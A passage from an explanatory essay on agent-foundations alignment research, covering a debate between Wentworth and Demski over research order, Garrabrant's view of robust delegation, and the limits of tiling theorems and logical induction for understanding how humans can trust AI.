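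Wentworth replied that researchers should start with an agent that takes in information, works something out and acts once. People knew that cats pursue goals, and had some idea what those goals were, long before anyone knew about evolution. He did not expect significant progress on agents that develop over time until researchers understood the simpler kind.

Demski conceded that starting with a fixed picture can be easier. But researchers had already studied that picture at length, so he expected more easy discoveries in the neglected direction. He also allowed that one might study how agents learn without addressing robust delegation.

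That concession counts against Garrabrant's claim that choosing a successor is the same task as pursuing one's goals while learning. If researchers can make progress on learning without working on delegation, the two are at least separate research topics.

Demski's later work has moved somewhat towards Wentworth's order. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), he bases his hopes for the year's research on a better understanding of concepts and abstraction.

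### A bad grouping or slow progress

The grouping could be right despite the lack of practical results, because very few people have worked on it. In 2024, Demski knew of nobody else still pursuing tiling. He attributed this partly to people's expectations about when powerful AI would arrive, since tiling theorems were still a long way from practical advice. His project in spring 2025 had four mentees, two of whom became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*.

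Some limits in the table look like they come from unfinished work. The most detailed 2025 theorem covers only modifications that change one response, and a later theorem may allow more. Small experiments might also help. Another commenter under Demski's post proposed taking a program that plays a game such as tic-tac-toe perfectly, changing its code slightly so that it plays worse, and studying how it could correctly repair itself. Researchers could then repeat this with larger changes.

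Other limits would remain however much more research of this kind people did. Better proofs about AI systems with formal goals will not give the landowner a formal goal, and a tic-tac-toe program that repairs itself perfectly will not help her find one. Demski's doubt about logical induction also concerns such a limit, because he was imagining that the research had already succeeded.

In one description of his research for MATS, he starts with the simpler case of an agent that trusts itself and aims to learn from it how humans can trust AI. In another, he goes directly to the pair of inductors that represent humans and AI. Grouping the two cases will have been useful if theorems about self-trust turn out to supply important steps in proofs about the pair. So far, those theorems compare an inductor only with its own later beliefs.
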